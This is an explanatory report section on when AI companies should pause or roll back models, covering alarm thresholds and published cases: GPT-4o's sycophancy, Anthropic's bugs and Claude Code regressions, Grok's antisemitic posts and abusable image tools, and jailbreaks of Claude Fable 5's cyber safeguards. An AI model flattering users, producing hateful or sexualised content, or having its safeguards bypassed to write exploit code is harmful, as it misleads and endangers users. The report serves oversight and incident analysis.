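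Waiting for a second check can also be expensive if the harm is fast or irreversible. Suppose the check takes one of the week's five working days. If the $400,000 of damage accumulates evenly, the expected damage during that day is 15% of $80,000, or about $12,000. Pausing the agent for the day would cost $24,000, so the company should leave it running during the check. But if the agent could permanently delete records on the first day, the expected damage from waiting is about $62,000, and the company should pause the agent before investigating.

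Some harms are so large that monitoring of this quality can't justify running the model. In a week without an alarm, the probability of a violation is still about 0.1%, or odds of 940 to 1 against. If a miss is more than 940 times as bad as a false trigger, the company shouldn't run the model even in a week without an alarm. It should either add a better safeguard or remove the access that makes the harm possible.

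### What users lose

Lost hours of work are the easiest part of C_false to estimate. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 revealed some of the other parts. OpenAI removed the model because it was launching a newer one, not because of a fault, but users who lose a model lose much the same thing whatever the reason.

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period. When an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and its existing conversations opened in GPT-5.

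Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and some cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. On 12 August he announced that it was back and that the company would give "plenty of notice" before removing it again. He later said that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

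Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work. One user described it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Users had learned the model's quirks and developed prompts to suit them, and much of that effort was wasted when the model changed. A company that estimates C_false from hours of downtime alone will miss this loss, which continues after the service returns.

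About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Abruptly withdrawing a model may put such a user's health at risk, and a fallback model may be a poor replacement even if it answers every question correctly.

These percentages don't measure how common such losses were, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, and most of ChatGPT's users never posted about the change. The strength of a protest is also a poor measure of how much good a model does. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern.

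How a company withdraws a model also seems to affect how much damage the withdrawal does. Lai found language about rights, consent or choice in 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice of model, and in 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts that used the most coercive terms, such as "forced", the share was 52%. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but OpenAI's (2026) own account also suggests that the suddenness mattered. It explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

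The company handled GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT differently. It first gave users more control over the tone of newer models, then announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave on 13 February. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and two weeks is a short time to rebuild a business process. A company responding to a dangerous fault may not be able to give even that much notice, but it can prepare a fallback and let customers test it before they need it.

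Restoring an older model can also bring back faults that the newer one fixed. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Restoring GPT-4o presumably brought back some of that risk for the subscribers who wanted the model most. The same could happen when a company rolls back an update, as OpenAI did with a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. C_false should therefore include the older version's known faults, which an operator can estimate by running its current tests on that version before launch.

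### Alarms that people stop answering

False triggers can also make people slower to respond to later triggers. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where monitors raise an alarm whenever a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood pressure crosses a limit.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors covered 77 beds and produced 2,558,760 alarms. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Specialist nurses judged 88.8% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they reviewed to be false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

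Staff can stop noticing alarms in these conditions. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. In a US survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff, cited in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, 78% said nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately.

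It is less clear how quickly this happens. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* describes a study of 36 nurses caring for 40 children. The researchers filmed the nurses, counted the alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action, and measured how long a nurse took to respond to the next potentially critical one.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on a general ward |
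|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model that couldn't adjust for differences between nurses or patients. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a later study of 100 children that did adjust for such factors and found that recent false alarms had no effect on response time. Only 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms needed action. Nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and in 10.4 minutes to others. They responded about twice as fast when the patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention. Livernois's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports the researchers' suggestion that years of exposure to useless alarms may matter more than exposure in the last two hours.

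The nurses seem to have judged how likely each kind of alarm was to be serious, which is sensible but fails when they misjudge one. A duty engineer would probably do the same. Two or three false withdrawals a year are far too few to cause the alarm fatigue seen in intensive care units, but an AI company may have hundreds of minor alerts a day feeding into its triggers. The engineer may give an alert for missing session logs no more attention than the others if it looks and sounds the same. A company can reduce this risk by deleting alerts that nobody acts on and giving the few serious ones a separate channel. It should also record how long people take to respond, because a lengthening delay is an early sign that they have stopped trusting the alarm.

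### A threshold that people can see coming

A trigger in China's stock market may have encouraged the event it was supposed to contain. After a crash in the summer of 2015, regulators introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. It would stop all trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if the change reached 7%.

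On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 pm. Trading halted, then resumed, and within seven minutes the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the index reached the 5% limit at 9:42 am and the 7% limit at 9:58 am, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day because, DW reported, it judged that the rule's negative effects outweighed its positive ones.

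A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it. When many traders do this, they push the price towards the limit, which economists call the magnet effect. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for it in second-by-second trading of contracts on the index. They found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the limit, and found no such pattern in a comparison period without the rule. But neither volatility nor the probability of an ordinary price fall increased.

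The rule was in force for only four trading days, so this evidence is limited. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) supports it with a mathematical model and US trading data, which show volatility rising as prices approach a halt. Chen warned in an interview (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*) that a limit can backfire if it is too tight for the market's normal volatility. He also recommended looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working properly, instead of relying on price alone.

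An AI trigger could cause a similar rush, though this is speculative. Suppose the payments company finds weakened tests in 0.9% of its agent's changes, just below the limit of 1%. The engineers know that every change will need a second reviewer once the rate crosses the limit, so they hurry their pending changes through while one reviewer is enough. They read those changes less carefully, which pushes the rate over the limit.

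Here people make the violation more likely by preparing for the response, whereas a manager who reclassifies tasks is trying to stay under the limit. Hiding the limit would prevent the rush, but engineers and auditors could then no longer check whether the company keeps its own rules. A better solution would be to apply the new requirement to changes already waiting for approval, so that nobody gains by hurrying.

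### Why companies may set triggers too loosely

Most of this section so far has given reasons to avoid false triggers, which may be the wrong emphasis for a company that already has strong incentives to keep its model running. Customers who lose a model complain the same day and may cancel, but people harmed by a model that stays in service may be scattered, may not know that the model was responsible, and may never have been customers.

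The threshold rule can hide this bias if a company counts only its own losses. Suppose the coding agent's faulty code would do $2 million of damage in a week. The payments company would bear $400,000 of that, and its customers the rest. If the company counts only its own share, the threshold is 120,000 / 400,000 = 30%, and it keeps the agent running after a single alarm. If it counts the full damage, the threshold is 120,000 / 2,000,000 = 6%, and the same alarm is more than enough to justify switching the agent off.

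The GPT-4o episode fits this worry. Within days of organised complaints and cancellations, OpenAI reversed a decision it had presented as an improvement. People who might have benefited from relying less on a chatbot had no comparable campaign. But the case is weak evidence about safety triggers, since OpenAI hadn't removed the model to stop a harm, and giving users more time to adjust was a reasonable response.

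A company may also ignore some of the harm that withdrawal causes. If a clinic depends on a model and has no fallback, its patients may suffer far more than the vendor does. The company's threshold is biased if it bears a larger share of the harm from withdrawing the model than of the harm from leaving it running, or the reverse. A regulator may instead be biased towards withdrawal, because people will blame it more readily for a harm it failed to prevent than for a useful service it interrupted. An authority that forces a suspension, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, may therefore weigh the same evidence differently from the vendor.

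An organisation can limit its bias by having someone whose pay doesn't depend on the product estimate the losses from false and missed triggers, including losses to outsiders. It should do this before launch, when no customer is threatening to leave. It can record the estimates next to the trigger, so that anyone who later wants to loosen it has to explain which estimate was wrong.

### Choosing a smaller first response

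Besides switching the agent off or doing nothing, the payments company could require a second reviewer for every change. Suppose this costs $10,000 a week and prevents half of the $400,000 damage. The table shows the expected saving from each response compared with doing nothing, using the company's own costs.

| Evidence | Probability of a violation | Second reviewer for a week | Switch off for a week |
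|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.1% | −$9,800 | −$119,600 |
| One alarm | 15% | +$20,800 | −$58,500 |
| Two independent alarms | 77% | +$143,200 | +$186,400 |

The second reviewer is worth adding once the probability passes 5%. Switching the agent off is better only above 55%, because it has to improve on using the second reviewer, not just on doing nothing. The company should therefore bring in the reviewer after one alarm and shut the agent down after a second, independent alarm. If the second check finds nothing, the probability falls back to 2% and the company can drop the extra review.

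Graded responses work only if the first one has time to take effect. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, whereas the US market now halts at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. Mild responses can also cause problems that the company doesn't expect. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu describes such changes as part of the GPT-4o controversy, although users kept access to the service throughout.

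Two-stage confirmation is most useful when the full response is expensive and the harm builds up slowly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for a similar problem, where acting on every intrusion alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A company can combine confirmation with a graded response, as in the table, for some protection while it waits. It also needs a deadline for the second check, because otherwise a manager who doesn't want to withdraw the model can keep asking for more evidence.

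Separate thresholds for imposing and lifting a restriction make it less likely to start and stop by chance. Suppose the payments company uses a single threshold. It requires engineers to approve every command when its command filter blocks fewer than 97 of 100 planted commands in the weekly drill, and lifts the requirement as soon as the filter reaches 97 again. If the filter really blocks 97% of such commands, it will fail about 35% of drills by chance. The requirement will then start or stop in nearly half of all weeks, and engineers will soon stop taking it seriously.

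The company could instead lift the requirement only after two drills in a row in which the filter blocks at least 99 of 100 planted commands. A filter that still blocks 97% would pass both drills about 4% of the time, while a repaired one that blocks 99.5% would pass both about 83% of the time. Engineers would have to spend at least two weeks approving commands, even when the first alarm was false. Running the two drills on consecutive days would reduce that to two days, as long as staff use different planted commands each time.

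Hospitals face a related problem with alarms that sound repeatedly for the same condition. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors raise an alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, only when it starts and when it ends. For several other measurements, they recommend an adjustable delay so that a brief spike doesn't set off an alarm. An AI operator can use the same kind of delay for a noisy measure, such as the share of requests its safety classifier flags, but should not use one when an agent has just altered live payment data.

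## How have AI companies rolled models back in practice?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published accounts of updates they later reversed. The accounts give dates and causes, so an outsider can work out how long each fault lasted and how the company learned of it. No company mentions a limit set before launch that required it to act.

### OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal, that had each looked good when staff tested them separately.

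In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The new signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

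OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Results on standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat were generally good. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some of the experts who spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem.

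The company launched the model despite the testers' impressions because users in the A/B test had reacted well. The test was poor evidence against those impressions, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and training had just rewarded the model for answers that users rate highly. A flattering model does well on both measures, so the test result added little.

OpenAI staff spent the weekend watching usage, internal signals and feedback, while people on social media mocked the model's effusive praise. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and Sam Altman that day called the recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", CTV News reported. Late that night staff edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid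 introducing new faults. Free users got the old version first, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), and paying subscribers were still waiting when Altman announced the rollback on Tuesday.

OpenAI recognised the fault about three days after the release began and finished reversing it after about five. OpenAI doesn't name the person or group that approved the launch or ordered the rollback. Anthropic and xAI don't name theirs either, but Waymo's recall reports name the committee that restricted its cars.

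### OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measure or a tester's judgement. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would publish known limitations even with small updates.

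Under the new rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. The public evidence on whether OpenAI has stopped any launch this way since is mixed, and outsiders can't easily tell because an update that never ships doesn't appear in the release notes.

In May 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant four weeks after releasing it. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes Michelle Pokras, a research lead at the company, who listed sycophancy among the things the new version improved. This suggests OpenAI now compares versions for sycophancy before release. It also means the first version was more sycophantic than its replacement, though perhaps not enough to justify blocking its launch. OpenAI did worse on its promise about limitations. The entry for this update in its *Model Release Notes* covers readability and pacing but doesn't mention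 sycophancy or list known limitations.

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to its training for a "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors highly. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that a safety researcher asked for the two words to be included in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits, which showed that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The habit persisted in early testing of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI added a line about it to the system prompt of Codex, its coding agent.

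The habit of mentioning goblins was a personality change caused by an unforeseen side effect of a reward signal, and it grew over several launches. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* contrasts it with faults that show up as a falling test score. The habit was too minor to justify blocking a launch, but a more harmful one could spread the same way if nobody thought to measure how often it occurred.

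### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Some users of Anthropic's Claude models began getting worse answers in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the cause was three separate bugs in the systems that run the models, not the models themselves.

From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers configured for a forthcoming version that accepts much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers made the misrouting much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to land there again, so an average over all traffic understated how bad the service was for those users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one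 misrouted message.

On 25 August engineers introduced two more bugs. The first was a wrong setting that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September. The second was a change to the code that picks each next word. It exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and the code could then leave out the most likely word. Engineers rolled this change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

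Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too. This was sensible even if Sonnet 4 was unaffected, because an unnecessary rollback would have reduced computing efficiency only slightly.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely moved. Privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day. Keeping a dated list of every change and checking it whenever complaints rise would be an easy way to fix that last problem.

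Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a sceptical Hacker News commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Anthropic did add one such check, for unexpected characters in the output.

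Anthropic handles visible failures much faster. In January 2026, two incidents caused many requests to Claude Opus 4.5 to fail for about two hours in total. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) shows that in one incident, staff reported an investigation at 07:27 and were monitoring a fix 12 minutes later. These failures produced errors that a computer can count, unlike the bugs of August 2025.

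### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months after those promises, Anthropic's tests missed another decline, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the models. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had been slightly less intelligent and much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company changed it back. A better monitor would not have helped, since Anthropic knew about the loss and had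 judged it worthwhile. A limit agreed beforehand on how much intelligence it would trade for speed might have led Anthropic to debate the change several weeks earlier.

The second change was supposed to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour by deleting the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again at every turn. The agent no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster.

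This change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's staff had used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after release. Anthropic later gave the faulty code, with related code for context, to its newer model, Opus 4.7, which found the bug, although Opus 4.6 did not.

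In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

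A drop that small is hard to detect. Suppose a change reduces the share of test tasks a model solves from 70% to 67%. If the test has 500 tasks, chance alone would often produce a 3-point difference between two runs on separate sets of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company would need about 3,800 tasks for each version. It could use fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its test. It was right not to wait for stronger evidence, because removing one instruction had little downside for users beyond longer answers.

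Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but could not at first tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the faults. Some customers did their own measuring, though users can correctly notice that a product has got worse and still misidentify the cause. Stella Laurenzo, who runs AI infrastructure at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, according to the blog Rentier Digital. She attributed the decline to updates from February, before the first change that Anthropic later named. When StanAngeloff shared the analysis on Hacker News, in *Issue*, a member of the Claude Code team replied that one of the suspected updates only hid the model's reasoning from the screen.

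A company and outsiders can also disagree about how much worse a model has become. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites a security firm that measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 3%, which covers the effect of one instruction on one test. A company that dismisses complaints also loses some of the users most likely to send useful ones. Nolan reports that Anthropic implied in early messages that users were largely to blame, and that some users had cancelled their subscriptions.

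Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will give changes that might reduce intelligence a trial period and release them gradually. More of its staff will use the same version as customers, which might have exposed the second fault sooner.

### Grok's prompts and images, 2025 and 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people who tag it on the social network X, so its failures are public. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some code that supplies the bot with instructions. The update brought back old ones, including a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another about matching the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

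xAI staff noticed Grok's posts the next morning. They disabled the bot on X, 16 hours after the update, according to the company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI ran experiments to identify the instructions responsible, deleted them, and simulated the posts that had triggered the fault to check that it was gone.

xAI took the bot offline without waiting for a complete fix. Anthropic reversed each of its Claude Code changes only after working out what was wrong with it. Going back to the February version of the whole product might have ended the decline sooner, though customers would have lost every improvement since then as well.

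The statement may not give the full cause, since a new instruction may have contributed alongside the old code. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, xAI published the instruction on 6 July, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and removed it on the evening of 8 July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also connects the incident with the published instructions.

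Outsiders could see that line because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts after an earlier failure. In May 2025 somebody changed the prompt without authorisation, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change had circumvented its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The Decoder reported that the company restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. That team, if it was working by July, did not prevent 16 hours of offensive posts.

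Deleting the instructions didn't fully fix the problem either. Within days, people who asked the new Grok 4 for its surname got undesirable answers, because the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI said it had adjusted the prompts to address this (quoted in Willison, 2025). A rollback restores the software, but the model may still encounter effects of the failure in its inputs, such as web search results.

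xAI restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026, after people had used them to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. It first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, to stop anonymous abuse, as DW reported. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) describes the wider restriction that followed about a week later. On 14 January xAI announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. It also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

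By then the company had faced weeks of criticism and several government investigations. Gizmodo pointed out that the rules differed depending on whether people tagged Grok in a post or used its separate tab. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited reports that the editing block was not yet working. TechSpot (2026) cited other reports that the block was easy to get around. An operator that blocks a function should therefore test every way of reaching it, and count the withdrawal as complete only when the block works for all of them.

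### How long the reversals took

The table also includes two smaller cases from OpenAI's release notes. In June 2025 the company rolled back a new version of o4-mini. In January 2026 it accidentally shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its Extended setting. All periods run from the start of the release.

| Fault | What raised the alarm | Company recognised it | Company reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
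| Grok, old instructions | Offensive public posts, which staff noticed | The next morning | Disabled after 16 hours |
| Claude Code, word limit | A test during an investigation of complaints | Within 4 days | 4 days |
| GPT-4o, flattery | Users' feedback and internal signals | 3 days | Prompt edit after 3 days, rollback complete after 5 |
| o4-mini, more flagged content | Automated monitoring | Less than a week | Rollback began in less than a week |
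| Claude, stray characters | Complaints | 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude, compiler fault | Complaints | Not stated | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Complaints | More than a week to find the cause | 15 days |
| GPT-5.2, shorter thinking | Not stated | Not stated | 25 days |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Complaints | Not stated | Fix began after 30 days, complete after 44 |
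| Claude Code, less reasoning | Complaints | Knew of the loss before release | 34 days |
| Grok, sexualised images | Public criticism and government investigations | Not stated | Restricted in stages after weeks of criticism |

Companies generally acted faster when a single answer, such as an antisemitic post, was enough to reveal a fault than when the evidence had to build up over many, as with forgetful coding sessions. The word limit is an exception, because Anthropic was already looking for faults when it released that change. But how obvious a fault is doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. A model that gave slightly wrong drug doses in private conversations could do more damage than Grok's posts and might go unnoticed for as long as the misrouted requests did.

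### Did users or thresholds start the rollbacks?

Counted by episode, users' reports led to three of the seven responses in the table, and wider public criticism led to a fourth. Counting each fault separately would credit users' reports with starting or driving seven of 11 responses, which overstates the evidence because Anthropic's six faults belong to only two episodes. xAI says its staff noticed Grok's posts, which everyone on X could also see, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it discovered the GPT-5.2 mistake. Lacsina reports in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* that Meta's removal of the feature in July 2026 also followed a public backlash. These counts leave out OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, which no fault prompted, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which an authority forced.

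The clearest counterexample is o4-mini. OpenAI released a new version to improve the length of its answers, then rolled it back less than a week later because automated monitoring detected "an increase in content flags". OpenAI doesn't say whether the increase crossed a preset limit or a person judged it too large, or whether the model was really producing more forbidden content. If the answers had become longer, for example, a classifier would have had more text to flag. But even a false trigger would have disrupted users little, since they had had the new version for only a few days.

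Preset triggers are easier to find where the response is small. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the system can pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide how to proceed. A false trigger inconveniences only that user. The published cases suggest that people still decide each time whether to roll back a whole model.

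Published cases are a biased sample, because companies have most reason to explain a fault in detail when customers have already noticed it. OpenAI published two long posts about GPT-4o's flattery and one sentence about o4-mini. In January 2026, Anthropic's engineers rolled back a faulty change to Claude Code two days after introducing it, and a team member mentioned this in a forum reply.

This bias could make the less common trigger look like the more common one. Suppose a company rolls back 100 faulty updates in a year, of which its monitoring caught 80 and users found 20. It publishes accounts of ten that users found and two that monitoring caught. Users would seem to have prompted 83% of the rollbacks, when the real figure is 20%.

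An absence of reported rollbacks is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes list no model rollback between 14 August and 30 October 2026, although the company released at least five new models in that time. The launches may have gone well, or staff may have caught faults while only a few users had the new version. Companies could show which explanation is right by publishing a count of all their reversals, including those during gradual releases, and stating who or what first raised the alarm in each case. Even that count would omit faults that neither users nor monitoring had detected.

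## What did the forced suspension of Claude Fable 5 show?

The US government decided that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had a fault, and Anthropic disagreed. In most of the cases so far, the company made that decision about its own model.

Anthropic launched both products on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5's classifiers are meant to keep the public from using those skills. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that US officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5.

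At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. US export rules also cover foreigners inside the country, so the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the law hasn't settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

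The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic committed in return to find and fix security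 risks without being asked, tell the government about malicious activity, and contribute to standards for later models.

### What each side said

The government never published its technical evidence, so its reasons are known only from the letter and from what officials told reporters. The letter cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The administration also said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

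*Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState that relies partly on NBC News, reports a broader reason from an unnamed official. The official said that the administration had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined, and that the models had to stay restricted until the government had hardened its own security systems, which could take several weeks. Neither of Anthropic's two posts about the suspension mentions a request to pause.

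Anthropic could fix a jailbreak by blocking the technique, but that would not make an unprepared government any better prepared. The order also covered Mythos 5, which fits the government's lack of preparation better than it fits the jailbreak. Mythos 5 users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new.

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass.

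Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, then gave more detail in a post on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. Weaker models that Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

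This account comes from a company with a great deal to lose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that it had filed for a public listing that month. The post doesn't say how many attempts each model needed, or whether the weaker models got hints about where to look, which matters because a flaw is much easier to find when the model is told which file contains it.

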